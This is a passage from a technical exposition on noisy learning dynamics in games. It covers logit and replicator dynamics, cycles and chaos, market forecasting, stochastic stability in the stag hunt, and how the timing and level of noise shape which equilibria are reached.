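The list (2, −1, −1) is the original disturbance. The list (0, 1, −1) represents a shift of people from scissors to paper, at right angles to it. By symmetry, the same split works for any small disturbance. Relative to the size of the disturbance, the outward part is r = β(b − a)/6 and the sideways part is w = β(a + b)/(2√3).

Under the logit dynamic, the state moves towards the logit response and away from where it is now, so the disturbance grows at the rate r − 1 while it turns at the rate w. If losses are larger than wins, it shrinks only as long as

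β < 6/(b − a).

With a = 1 and b = 2, the limit is β = 6, where the outward push exactly balances the pull back to the centre. The population then cycles from rock to paper to scissors without moving closer to the centre or further from it. This is a Hopf bifurcation, where a rest point loses stability through oscillation. One cycle takes about 1.2 units of time, and a typical person reconsiders about once per unit. If wins are at least as large as losses, r is never positive, and the uniform state is stable at every β.

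Smooth Q-learning has the same limit, because near the uniform state its equation is the logit dynamic's equation divided by β.

The limit changes when two separate players respond to each other's play. Disturbances that push the players in opposite directions then grow when wins are larger than losses, so the limit is 6/|a − b|. Only the zero-sum game, with a = b, is stable at every β. This agrees with the previous section's result for games with two separate roles.

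### Timing

If a = b = 1 and everyone switches at once, as in iterated logit response, the new state is the logit response to the old one. The outward part is then zero and the sideways part is β/√3. Each step therefore turns the disturbance by a quarter of a circle and multiplies its size by β/√3, so the disturbance grows if β is above √3 ≈ 1.73.

For example, suppose β is 2 and 40% start by playing rock, with 30% playing each of the other two moves. After one step, 40% play paper. After three steps, 41% play scissors, and after four, 45% play rock. The logit dynamic with the same β would shrink the disturbance by almost two thirds in each unit of time.

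The difference comes entirely from timing. If only a share s of the population revises at each step, the disturbance keeps a fraction 1 − s of its old size and gains a sideways part of sβ/√3. By Pythagoras, it shrinks if (1 − s)² + s²β²/3 is below 1, which means

β² < 3(2 − s)/s.

| Share revising at each step | Highest β at which small disturbances shrink |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 1/2 | 3 |
| 1/10 | 7.5 |
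| 1/100 | 24 |

A population of very precise players can therefore settle if they revise slowly, and a noisy population can fail to settle if all its players revise at the same time.

In stochastic fictitious play, the share of the average that changes in each round falls over time as 1/(t + 1). Substituting this for s turns the condition into β² < 3(2t + 1). With β = 50, small disturbances can grow for about the first 416 rounds and shrink only after that. Someone who stopped an experiment after 100 rounds might conclude that play never settles.

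### Stable cycles, and equilibria that appear and disappear

When β is above 6/(b − a), the logit dynamic must end in a cycle. The uniform state is the only rest point and it repels play, and the state can't leave the triangle of possible shares. By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, a path in two dimensions that stays in a bounded region and can't approach a rest point has to approach a closed loop.

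Under the replicator dynamic, which has no noise, the product of the three shares falls at every state except the uniform one if losses are larger than wins, so play spirals out towards the edges of the triangle, where some action has almost disappeared. If wins are larger, play spirals in. Closed loops exist only when a = b, and then there is one through every starting point. Hommes and Ochea (2012), in *Multiple equilibria and limit cycles in evolutionary games with Logit Dynamics*, concluded that three actions are enough for stable cycles under the logit dynamic but not under the replicator dynamic. A stable cycle attracts play that starts nearby, so it survives small changes in the payoffs, unlike the loops at a = b.

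Hommes and Ochea also found a fold bifurcation, in which two new equilibria appear at the same point and then move apart. The coordination game from the section on equilibrium, which pays 2 if both players choose A and 1 if both choose B, also has one. When β is below about 3.1, the only logit equilibrium has most people playing A. At 3.1 a second one appears, with 12% playing A, and as β rises further it splits into a stable equilibrium with fewer A players and an unstable one with more. Under the replicator dynamic, the only mixed rest point has a third of people playing A, and rest points can't appear or disappear because there is no noise to vary. In Hommes and Ochea's example, some equilibria that appear at one level of noise vanish at another, so the number of equilibria doesn't simply rise with β.

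Under the logit dynamic, a single population with three actions can cycle but can't be chaotic, because its state has only two independent shares and paths in a plane can't cross each other. A fourth action adds a third dimension, which makes chaos possible. *Multiple steady states, limit cycles and chaotic attractors in evolutionary games* (2010), a working paper by Hommes and Ochea, reports chaos in a four-action game under a "weighted" version of the logit dynamic. The chaos arises through period doubling, in which a cycle starts to repeat only every second time round, then every fourth, and so on without end.

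Play can also cycle in games between a few individual players. *Mixed Equilibria and Dynamical Systems Arising from Fictitious Play in Perturbed Games* (Benaïm and Hirsch, 1999) studies a game invented by James Jordan, in which three players each choose between two actions. Player 1 gets 1 for matching player 2 and −1 otherwise. Player 2 gets the same payoffs for matching player 3, and player 3 wants to do the opposite of player 1. The only equilibrium, with or without noise, has everyone choosing each action half the time.

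Near that equilibrium, a small shift in one player's probability shifts the logit response of the player watching them by β times as much. After three links, the shift returns to the first player with its sign reversed, because of player 3. Under the logit dynamic, disturbances that travel round this loop grow at a rate of β/2 − 1. Benaïm and Hirsch proved that stochastic fictitious play converges to the equilibrium with probability one when β is below 2. When β is above 2, it converges there with probability zero, and average play approaches a cycle instead.

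If the players have different precisions, the geometric mean of those precisions replaces β in the growth rate. Players with precisions of 1, 1 and 10 would cycle, because the geometric mean is about 2.15. The convergence proof needs all three precisions to be below 2, so it doesn't cover precisions of 1, 1 and 4. In that case the equilibrium is stable against small disturbances, but a cycle might exist farther from it.

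These cycles are very slow. One loop near the threshold takes 3.6 units of time in the logit dynamic, where time corresponds to the logarithm of the number of rounds. The total number of rounds played therefore grows about 38-fold during each loop. A loop that starts in round 100 ends at about round 3,800, and the next ends at about round 140,000. The players' average frequencies keep drifting, but someone who watched for a few thousand rounds would hardly see a cycle.

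The same game is less stable if all players revise at once. Each step of iterated logit response multiplies a small disturbance by β, so play no longer settles once β reaches 1.

In these examples, more noise makes play more stable, but *The madness of people* (Paarporn, 2023) describes a population in which too much noise also causes trouble. People share a resource, such as a pasture, and choose between restraint and overuse. In one example, the resource recovers only while more than 5/9 of them show restraint. When the resource is plentiful, overuse always has the higher payoff. When it is nearly gone, restraint has the higher payoff as long as more than a quarter of people show it.

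For β below 0.37, people choose too randomly for enough of them to show restraint, and the resource collapses. Between 0.37 and 5.68, the resource settles at a positive level, which is 57% of its maximum at β = 5. A Hopf bifurcation occurs at 5.68, above which the resource and people's behaviour cycle together, with swings that grow as β rises. Above about 7.84, the cycle disappears and the resource collapses again, now because hardly anyone shows restraint. Just below that point, the starting state determines whether the resource cycles or collapses. Paarporn compares this with a model in which people imitate whoever is doing better. With these payoffs, the resource in that model always collapses.

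### A market that calms down and then forgets why

Chaotic play stays within bounds and never repeats, and two paths that start almost together separate exponentially fast until they are unrelated. The Lyapunov exponent measures the average rate of separation, and a positive exponent is the usual sign of chaos.

Brock and Hommes (1997), in *A Rational Route to Randomness*, found chaos in a market where firms use the logit rule to choose how they forecast prices. Firms decide how much to produce before they know the price. A firm can pay C for a perfect forecast, or it can assume for free that the price will be the same as last time. Each season, firms choose between the two forecasts based on the profits each one earned.

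Galanis, Kollias and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing Heterogeneous Dynamic Heuristic Selection*, give the equations. Let P be the distance of the price from its steady level. Supply rises by b, and demand falls by B, for each unit of price. If a share p of firms buys the forecast, the next price is

P′ = −[b(1 − p)/(B + bp)] × P.

If nobody buys the forecast and b is larger than B, the price overshoots by more each season. A high price makes the naive firms produce too much, the price falls too low, and they then produce too little. If everyone buys the forecast, the price goes straight to its steady level. The profit from the good forecast, minus the profit from the free one, is

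(b/2)(P′ − P)² − C.

A good forecast is therefore worth buying only when prices move a lot. At the steady price the forecasts are equally accurate, and a share of only 1/(1 + exp(βC)) buys the expensive one. The market is stable if that share is large enough to stop the price from overshooting by more each time, which gives the condition

β < (1/C) ln[(b + B)/(b − B)].

When b = 2, B = 1 and C = 1, the limit is β = ln 3 ≈ 1.1, where a quarter of the firms buy the forecast. The table shows what happens at β = 5 if the price starts 0.10 above its steady level.

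| Season | Share of firms with the good forecast | Price, relative to steady level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.7% | −0.20 |
| 2 | 1% | 0.38 |
| 3 | 3% | −0.69 |
| 4 | 67% | 0.20 |
| 5 | 25% | −0.20 |
| 6 | 1% | 0.38 |
| 7 | 3% | −0.68 |
| 8 | 64% | 0.21 |

While the price is close to its steady level, almost no firm pays for the forecast, so the price swings nearly double each season. By season 3 they are so large that the forecast would have paid for itself, and two thirds of the firms buy it for season 4. Their purchases steady the price, so the forecast is again not worth buying.

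The swings in this example almost repeat every four seasons. At higher β, Brock and Hommes found irregular prices that approach a strange attractor, a complicated set on which motion is chaotic. How long the next calm period lasts depends on how close the price came to its steady level, and tiny differences in that distance grow with each swing. The instability arises because firms respond sharply to profits. If they chose more noisily, more of them would keep buying the forecast when it isn't profitable, and the market would be stable.

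Galanis and colleagues tested whether this depends on the logit formula by replacing the Gumbel shocks with normal ones, giving a probit model. They scaled the two models to be as similar as possible, so that with two options the choice probabilities never differ by more than one percentage point. The steady price loses stability at almost the same point, β ≈ 0.80 under logit and the equivalent of 0.82 under probit. A two-season cycle follows in both models, and both are chaotic at high precision.

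In between, the logit and probit models disagree. At a precision of about 2.9, the logit market repeats every four seasons, while the probit market is chaotic. In a simulation of a million periods, the logit market visited only four points, and the probit market filled out a strange attractor. The chaos in the probit market disappears as precision rises, and returns at about the point where the logit market also becomes chaotic. The general pattern is therefore reliable, but a prediction of chaos at a particular β is not, since it can depend on a difference of one percentage point in a distribution that economists chose for convenience.

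### Chaos without any noise

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, showed that learning can be chaotic even without noise. Two players learn rock-paper-scissors by the replicator dynamic, which is smooth Q-learning with β at infinity. One player gets ε for a tie and the other gets −ε, so the game is zero-sum. Its only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose each action a third of the time.

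The researchers used five starting points. One player began at 50% rock, between 1% and 5% paper and the rest scissors, and the other always began at 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors. With ε = 0, play was regular from all five points, with every Lyapunov exponent close to zero. Play was chaotic from three of the points with ε = 0.25 and from four with ε = 0.5. The largest exponent was 0.062, which means a small difference between two paths grows tenfold in about 37 units of time. Regular and chaotic paths lie so close together that nobody can tell from a starting point which kind it will produce.

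In a zero-sum game without noise, the Kullback–Leibler distance between play and the equilibrium never changes, so play wanders, sometimes chaotically, among states at the same distance. Physicists call such a system Hamiltonian. The convergence proof for smooth Q-learning implies that even a little noise makes this distance fall at a rate of at least 1/β. Any noise therefore eliminates the chaos, though slowly if β is large.

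Each player also earns the same long-run average payoff as at the Nash equilibrium, although the payoff varies more from moment to moment. Sato and colleagues argue that chaos may be the expected result when clever players don't reach the equilibrium. If one player's learning followed a regular pattern, the other could predict and exploit it, which would end the pattern. A chaotic path is much harder to exploit. They conjectured, but didn't prove, that sufficiently sophisticated learners would always end up either at a Nash equilibrium or in chaos.

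When the tie payoffs don't sum to zero, the system is no longer Hamiltonian. If the sum is negative, play cycles from almost pure rock to almost pure paper to almost pure scissors, staying longer near each one every time. If the sum is positive, play follows the same cycle, but the lengths of the stays are irregular. A follow-up, *Coupled Replicator Equations*, added memory decay, which works like noise, and found that learning in games that aren't zero-sum can still produce stable cycles and chaos.

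In *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked how much noise it takes to end chaos when actions also change the situation players face next. They used a version of matching pennies with two states. In state A player 1 wins if the coins match, and in state B player 2 wins if they match. The state changes whenever player 1 shows heads. Each player estimates the discounted long-run value of each action in each state and adjusts its choices by smooth Q-learning.

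Without noise, a suitably weighted volume of starting points provably never shrinks, so no mixed equilibrium can attract the play around it. If players care only about the current round, play follows closed loops. As they give more weight to the future, play becomes more complicated, and at high weights it becomes chaotic. With a discount factor of 0.95, changing the starting probabilities by 0.001 made the paths diverge completely.

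With a noise level of 0.1 (β = 10), the Lyapunov exponent was negative at every discount factor tested, and ten randomly chosen starting points all led to the equilibrium where everyone plays heads half the time. Play settles because noise makes players forget. The log odds between two actions grow with the difference in their values but also decay at a rate of 1/β, so the effect of a past difference fades unless the difference persists. An equilibrium is stable exactly when this decay is faster than the rate at which the players' responses to each other amplify a small disturbance. The limit in rock-paper-scissors follows from the same rule, with an amplification rate of (b − a)/6 and a decay rate of 1/β.

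### Experience-weighted attraction and random games

These examples are all special games. To find out how common cycles and chaos are, researchers have simulated learning in games with random payoffs, usually with a rule called experience-weighted attraction (EWA). Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho proposed it to describe how people learn in experiments. Each player keeps a score Qᵢ for each action, called its attraction, and chooses action i with probability proportional to exp(βQᵢ). After each round, the player updates a measure N of accumulated experience, and then the attractions:

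N(t + 1) = φ(1 − κ)N(t) + 1

Qᵢ(t + 1) = [φ N(t) Qᵢ(t) + wᵢ × (payoff of action i in round t)] / N(t + 1)

The weight wᵢ is 1 for the action the player took and δ for all others. With δ = 0, players learn only from what they did, and with δ = 1 they give equal weight to what they could have done. φ is the share of old experience they keep, and κ sets whether attractions behave like averages or totals.

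Several rules from earlier sections are special cases. With δ = 1, φ = 1 and κ = 0, each action's attraction is its average payoff, and the rule is stochastic fictitious play. Changing κ to 1 turns the averages into totals, which gives exponential weights.

Galla and Farmer (2013), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, used this rule with δ = 1 and κ = 1. They wrote α for the memory loss, 1 − φ, and replaced the opponent's actual move with its choice probabilities, so that learning involves no chance:

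Qᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − α)Qᵢ(t) + uᵢ.

Here uᵢ is the expected payoff of action i. When play is at rest, Qᵢ equals uᵢ/α, and the choice probabilities are proportional to exp((β/α)uᵢ). A rest point is therefore a logit equilibrium with precision β/α, and forgetting faster has the same effect as choosing with more noise. If α and β are both small, the process is close to smooth Q-learning with noise level α/β.

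Galla and Farmer's 2011 preprint of the same title describes simulations in which two players had 50 actions each and β was 0.01. The researchers drew each game's payoffs from a normal distribution and then kept them fixed. They varied the memory loss α and the correlation Γ between the two players' payoffs. Γ is −1 in a zero-sum game, 0 if the payoffs are unrelated and 1 if both players always get the same payoff.

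They found three regimes:

| Memory | Payoffs | Long-run play |
|---|---|---|
| Short (large α) | Strongly opposed (Γ near −1) | One equilibrium, reached from every start |
| Long (small α) | Less strongly opposed | Cycles or chaos |
| Long (small α) | Positively correlated | A very large number of stable equilibria |

In the chaotic regime, an action could have a probability as low as 10⁻⁷² for long periods and then suddenly become common. Total payoffs changed in bursts separated by quiet periods, much as prices do in financial markets. The chaos had the most dimensions when Γ was about −0.6 and memory was long, and the researchers didn't know why. Their calculation of the edge of the stable regime for games with infinitely many actions matched the simulations well.

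An observer with enough data can forecast a cycle or a low-dimensional pattern of play by looking for similar moments in the past. This rarely works when the pattern has many dimensions, because similar moments almost never recur. Galla and Farmer conjectured from this that some games are impossible to learn by any method, but they tested only this family of learning rules.

*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) extended the analysis to more players. In one set of simulations, three players had 20 actions each, and their payoffs were about halfway between unrelated and zero-sum. With β fixed, play reached an equilibrium when α was 0.1, followed a cycle at 0.038, and was chaotic in a few dimensions at 0.037 and in many dimensions at 0.01. As the number of players grows, the region where play always reaches a single equilibrium shrinks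 towards nothing. In some games with long memories, play looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settled, so slow learning can look like chaos in a short simulation.

In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2019) point to best-reply cycles as the reason large random games are so hard to learn. If two players take turns choosing the best response to each other's last action, they may reach a pair of actions that neither wants to leave, or they may cycle through the same actions repeatedly, as in matching pennies. The researchers found that these cycles predict when six well-known learning rules fail to converge, and that they dominate in games with many actions and opposed interests.

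The results describe typical real games only if real games resemble random draws. Potential games, zero-sum games and supermodular games, where learning settles, are very rare among random games but common in practice. A road network with 50 routes, for example, is a complicated game, but it is a potential game. The parameters of real learners are also uncertain. Galla and Farmer say that values estimated from experiments put them near or inside the chaotic regime, but most of those experiments used games with few actions.

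### Fast learners on two roads

Chaos doesn't need many actions or opposed interests. In the first section's two-location game, location 1 pays 1.2 minus the share x of people who go there, and location 2 pays 0.5. Suppose the whole population uses exponential weights, so that its choices depend on total payoffs. From one round to the next, the share changes to

x′ = x / [x + (1 − x) exp(β(x − 0.7))].

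Players forget nothing, so the interior rest point is the Nash equilibrium, x = 0.7. Metaxas and Sapsis (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events*, report the condition under which play always reaches this point. For these payoffs, the condition is β ≤ 2/(0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 9.5. Above that, players all move at once and overshoot, as they do under iterated logit response. At β ≈ 11, the share can settle into alternating between 50% and 90%, and at much higher β it becomes chaotic.

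The long-run average of x is nevertheless 0.7. In each round, the logarithm of the odds of location 1 falls by β(x − 0.7). Since the odds stay within fixed limits, these changes must average zero in the long run.

The swings still lower the population's average payoff, which is 0.5 minus the variance of x, because crowding reduces payoffs most when the crowd is largest. When x alternates between 50% and 90%, the variance is 0.04 and people earn 0.46 a round, while someone who always went to the same location would earn 0.50. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (2025) contrasts this with the chaos of Sato and colleagues, which does not lower the players' payoffs on average. The paper treats chaos among people with similar interests as more worrying than chaos between two opponents, because it means that people persistently fail to coordinate and waste a shared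 resource.

Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics*, showed that averages of this kind are predictable even when individual rounds aren't. They described the long-run distribution of x, which is how often play visits each region, and used it to calculate average payoffs, social cost and regret. For some parameters there is more than one such distribution, or a chaotic pattern exists alongside a periodic one, so average costs can depend on where play started.

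Metaxas and Sapsis added fear of rare disasters to the same model. Location 1 has a small chance of a severe disruption, such as an accident, and this chance rises slightly with the number of people there. Everybody shares an estimate of the risk, which moves a fraction k of the way towards the latest signal each round, so earlier signals still affect it. They add this estimate to the cost of location 1, with extra weight for severe outcomes.

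With this extra variable, the equilibrium can be stable against small disturbances while a cycle and a chaotic pattern also exist, so a large enough shock could move the population from the equilibrium into a lasting cycle or chaos with no change in payoffs or precision. Very fast learners, whose play is chaotic in the standard model, can become periodic here. The long-run average share still converges to the equilibrium in all these cases, so someone who looked only at averages would miss the difference between them.

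## Can noise decide which of several equilibria is reached?

Many games have several stable logit equilibria, and under the logit dynamic the starting point determines which one play reaches. But if players keep making occasional mistakes, a run of them will eventually move play from one equilibrium to another, and some equilibria are easier to leave than others. Raising the noise can also make an equilibrium disappear, and play may not return to it when the noise falls again.

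### One player at a time

In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does. A hunter who chooses stag gets 4 if the other does too, and 0 otherwise. Both choosing stag is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both choosing hare.

Lawrence Blume introduced log-linear learning in 1993. In each round, one randomly chosen player revises by the logit rule, given the others' current actions, while everyone else repeats their last action. With β = 1, the hunter who revises switches to hare with probability 0.27 if both are going for stag, and to stag with probability 0.05 if both are going for hare.

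Since every action always has some chance, play can get from any profile to any other. In the long run, each profile therefore takes up a fixed share μ of the rounds, wherever play started. In a potential game these shares have a simple formula. Take two profiles a and b that differ only in the action of player i, one of N players. Play moves from a to b if player i gets the chance to revise and picks the action in b:

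P(a → b) = (1/N) × exp(βuᵢ(b)) / D,

where D is the sum of exp(β × payoff) over all of player i's actions, given what the others are doing. The others do the same thing in both profiles, so D is also the same for the step back from b to a. Now look for shares at which play moves from a to b as often as from b to a:

μ(a) P(a → b) = μ(b) P(b → a).

Mathematicians call this condition detailed balance. Substituting the probabilities gives

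μ(a)/μ(b) = exp(β[uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(b)]) = exp(β[f(a) − f(b)]),

because in a potential game a player who changes action alone changes the potential f by as much as their own payoff. Shares proportional to exp(βf) satisfy the condition for every pair of profiles at once. If the flows between every pair balance, the shares stay constant, so these are the long-run shares.

The result is the logit formula again, applied to whole profiles instead of one player's actions. *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games (2012)* points out that this process is the same as Glauber dynamics, which physicists use to model magnets. The paper calls the long-run distribution a "logit equilibrium", but economists use that name for a fixed point, which is different. In the stag hunt at β = 1, each hunter chooses stag 6% of the time at the fixed point and 15% of the time under log-linear learning,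 where players respond to each other's actual moves and so tend to match.

The derivation needs a potential. Blume (1995) showed in *Population Games* that log-linear learning satisfies detailed balance only in potential games. In matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and 0, the players can cycle through the four profiles in a direction where whoever moves gains 1 each time. At β = 1, a full cycle in that direction is exp(4) ≈ 55 times as likely as one in the opposite direction, so detailed balance fails.

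We can set the potential of the stag hunt to 0 when the hunters choose differently. If one hunts stag, the other gains 1 by switching from hare to stag, so stag-stag has a potential of 1. If one hunts hare, the other gains 3 by switching from stag to hare, so hare-hare has a potential of 3.

| β | Both hunt stag | Both hunt hare | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
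| 3 | 0.002 | 0.997 | 0.0002 |

Hare wins although stag pays both players more. A stag hunter who switches to hare by mistake loses only 1, while a hare hunter who switches to stag loses 3 and so makes that mistake less often. Hare is the risk-dominant action, which in a symmetric game with two actions means it is the better reply to someone who picks each action half the time. Against such a player, hare pays 3 and stag pays 2. Stag would win only if hunting it together paid more than 6, twice what hare pays.

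As β goes to infinity, the long-run share of rounds spent at the profile with the highest potential approaches one. A profile is stochastically stable if its long-run share of rounds doesn't vanish as the noise vanishes. In the stag hunt, only hare-hare is stochastically stable.

### Mistakes that follow other rules

Under logit choice, mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, used a simpler kind of noise. Their players usually respond to payoffs but occasionally "mutate", and a mutation is equally likely however much payoff it loses. In the same year, Peyton Young published a related model in which players respond to a sample of past play.

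With this noise, the outcome depends on how many mistakes it takes to leave each equilibrium. Suppose 100 people hunt with random partners, and stag is the better choice only if more than 75% of them hunt it. About 25 mistakes are enough to move the population from stag to hare, while it takes about 75 to move it back. As mistakes become rarer, 75 of them become far less likely than 25, so hare is again the only stochastically stable outcome.

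With two hunters, uniform mistakes and logit noise give different results. A single mistake can move the pair from either equilibrium to the other, so with uniform mistakes the pair spends half its time at each in the limit of rare mistakes. Under logit, the mistake that leads away from stag has a probability of about exp(−β) and the one that leads away from hare about exp(−3β), so the pair spends almost all its time at hare when β is large. Blume found the same difference in small networks of players.

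Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, objected that nobody had explained what the mistakes were. The usual answer was that players were experimenting, but then they should experiment less when they are doing well. In one example, two players get 8 each if both choose action 1 and 6 each if both choose action 2. If they choose differently, the one who chose action 1 gets 0 and the other gets 4. If mistakes are equally likely whatever the population is playing, a large population ends up at action 2, because action 1 is the better reply only if more than 60% choose it.

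Now suppose that mistakes have probability ε when action 2 is the better reply, but only ε^α when action 1 is the better reply. The population leaves action 1 once 40% of it switches by mistake, and leaves action 2 once 60% does. If α is above 60/40 = 1.5, leaving action 1 is less likely even though it takes fewer mistakes, so the population ends up at action 1. Multiplying ε by a constant wouldn't change the outcome, because the probability of mistakes has to shrink at a faster rate.

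Bergin and Lipman proved that any long-run outcome that is possible without mistakes can be the one that survives if the mistake rates vary suitably from state to state. The theory therefore can't predict a convention without an explanation of why people depart from their best response.

Logit does involve such a claim, but it is about errors. In the same example, a player loses 4 by switching from action 1 and 6 by switching from action 2, so logit players also end up at action 2. People who experiment because they are dissatisfied with their payoffs might end up at action 1.

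Blume worked out which choice rules select the same equilibrium as logit in symmetric two-action games. Suppose the log odds of choosing one action over the other equal a precision times a function of the payoff gap. The rule then selects the risk-dominant action in every such game if a given gap favours either action equally strongly. Otherwise, it selects the other action in at least one game. Bergin and Lipman's experimenters fall outside this condition because their mistakes depend on more than the payoff gap.

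Blume also found that hare can win even when players are far-sighted. If players correctly foresee how the others will revise, care enough about the future and make few enough mistakes, the only equilibrium is to choose the risk-dominant action, here hare, at every opportunity.

Attitudes to risk can reverse the result, though. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, replaced each action's expected payoff by

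(1/ρ) ln(average of exp(ρ × payoff)),

where ρ is positive for players who like risk and negative for those who dislike it. Under both logit and uniform mistakes, enough liking for risk leads a population to the equilibrium with the highest payoff, and enough dislike leads it to the one with the best worst case. In a large population playing the stag hunt with uniform mistakes, stag wins if ρ is above about 0.61. That is a strong taste for risk, since such a player would value a coin toss between 4 and 0 as highly as a sure 3. If one equilibrium is both the safest and the best paid, it wins whatever the players' attitude.

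### Who revises, and how precisely

Log-linear learning assumes that players revise one at a time and are equally precise. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010), in *The logit-response dynamics*, worked out which profiles are stochastically stable when any group of players may revise together. They add up the payoff each revising player gives up by not choosing a best response. A profile is stochastically stable if play can reach it from all the others with the lowest total payoff given up. They used this method to show that logit learning no longer reliably selects the profile with the highest potential once the game isn't an exact potential game.

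A game in which the players always get the same payoff shows how this can happen:

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | 4 | 2 |
| Player 1 chooses B | 0 | 3 |

If both players have the same β, they end up at A-A. The easiest way out of B-B is for player 1 to switch to A, losing only 1, after which player 2 gains by following. Making player 1 ten times as precise has the same effect as multiplying that player's payoffs by ten, and it turns the game into a weighted potential game. Player 1 then almost never switches away from B-B, so the easiest way out is for player 2 to switch first, losing 3. Leaving A-A is still easier, because player 2 loses only 2 by switching to B and player 1 will follow. As β grows, the pair therefore spends nearly all its time at B-B, where both players earn less than at A-A.

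Timing can also matter. Suppose two drivers each choose one of two roads and get 1 if they choose different roads and 0 if they choose the same one. If they revise one at a time, they are on different roads in 95% of rounds at β = 3, and in nearly all rounds as β grows. If both revise in every round, they are on different roads exactly half the time at any β. Drivers on the same road both tend to switch, so they meet again on the other one. Moving from the same road to different roads is as likely as moving back, because either change happens only when exactly one driver makes a mistake.

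Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2015), in *Robust stochastic stability*, showed that logit learning leads to the equilibrium with the highest potential, no matter which players revise, if the game is symmetric with two actions and each action becomes more attractive as more people take it. The stag hunt meets these conditions.

### How long the long run is

A high β makes the long-run prediction sharper, but it also makes mistakes rarer, so play takes longer to get there. For the two hunters, the average waiting times follow from the revision probabilities:

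| β | Rounds from stag-stag to hare-hare | Rounds from hare-hare to stag-stag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 51 |
| 3 | 43 | 17,000 |
| 5 | 300 | 6.6 million |
| 10 | 44,000 | 20 trillion |

The wait to leave stag-stag grows roughly like 2exp(β), and the wait to leave hare-hare roughly like 2exp(3β). At β = 10, hare-hare is almost certain in the long run, but two hunters who start with stag will probably still be hunting it after 10,000 rounds. Physicists call such a long-lasting but temporary state metastable.

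Larger groups can take far longer. Blume calculated the wait for 25 people with uniform mistakes, in a game where the risk-dominant action becomes the better reply once 40% of them take it. If nobody takes it at first, each person has to revise about a million times on average before everyone does when the mistake rate is 0.1, and about 10¹⁵ times when it is 0.01. The wait is also long when players are very noisy, because all 25 rarely make the same choice by chance, so it is shortest at an intermediate noise level.

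The wait is much shorter if people interact only with their neighbours. Suppose the stag hunters sit in a ring and each hunts once with the person on either side. If one switches to hare by mistake, each neighbour would get 4 in total from stag and 6 from hare. If the neighbours revise before the first hunter corrects the mistake, hare spreads round the whole ring with no further mistakes. A single mistake can therefore be enough in a ring of any size, while a population that meets at random needs mistakes from a quarter of its members. Blume (1993) found in *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision* that when players interact with only a few neighbours, revising in random order can be enough to bring everyone to the risk-dominant action.

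Connections also affect coordination at a fixed β. Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos (2026), in *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality*, studied log-linear learning in a stag hunt on a network. They proved that if everyone has the same number of neighbours, the long-run chance that all players coordinate rises with that number. The precision sufficient for a given level of coordination is inversely proportional to the number of neighbours. Payoffs in their model add up over neighbours, so a player with more neighbours faces larger payoff gaps and makes fewer mistakes. In large networks with a given number of links, coordination is most likely when everyone has the same number of neighbours.

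*Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives the first upper bound, for general potential games, on the number of rounds log-linear learning needs to get within ε of the highest potential. The bound grows like exp(4β), and β has to rise with the number of possible profiles. With 10 players, 4 actions each, potentials between 0 and 1, ε = 0.1 and a second-best profile within 0.1 of the best, the required β is about 160 and the bound is above 10²⁸⁰ rounds. Actual play may get there much faster. But finding the best profile is NP-hard in general, so probably no learning rule can do it quickly in every large game.

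### Turning the noise down

Players could try to get both a short wait and a sharp result by starting with a low β and raising it. Engineers use the same idea, called simulated annealing, to search for the best of many possible designs. Players must raise β slowly enough to leave time for mistakes, unlike the bandit learner who raised it too quickly.

Suppose β = c ln t in round t. A hunter who revises at stag-stag then switches to hare with probability of about 1/t^c. If c is 1 or less, these probabilities sum to infinity, so the pair will eventually leave stag-stag. If c is above 1, the sum is finite and the pair may stay there forever. With c = 2 and a start in round 2, the chance that neither hunter ever switches is 54%. Hare-hare is harder to leave, and if c is above 1/3 the pair will leave it only a finite number of times. A schedule with c between 1/3 and 1 therefore leads to hare-hare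 and keeps play there, whichever equilibrium the hunters start from.

### Turning it up and down again

Noise can also change the outcome without a chance run of mistakes. Under smooth Q-learning, choice probabilities move continuously and play stays near a stable equilibrium, but that equilibrium moves when β changes. If β falls far enough, the equilibrium can vanish in a fold bifurcation (Leonardos and Piliouras call it a saddle-node bifurcation) like those in the previous section.

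In a logit equilibrium of the stag hunt, each hunter chooses stag with probability p, where ln(p/(1 − p)) = β(4p − 3). There is always a solution in which the hunters mostly choose hare, but solutions in which they mostly choose stag exist only if β is above about 3.59. The table shows how two players who start near stag-stag at β = 10 behave as β falls slowly to 3.5 and then rises slowly back to 10.

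| β | Stag hunting while β falls | Stag hunting while β rises again |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.995% | under 0.01% |
| 5 | 99% | under 0.01% |
| 4 | 97% | under 0.01% |
| 3.6 | 93% | under 0.01% |
| 3.5 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

As β falls from 3.6 to 3.5, the players stop hunting stag almost entirely, and they don't start again when β recovers, because the hare equilibrium exists at every β. If β had fallen only to 3.7, they would have gone back to hunting stag. At β = 5, the players may therefore be at either equilibrium, and an observer can tell which only from the past values of β. Physicists and economists call this dependence on the past hysteresis.

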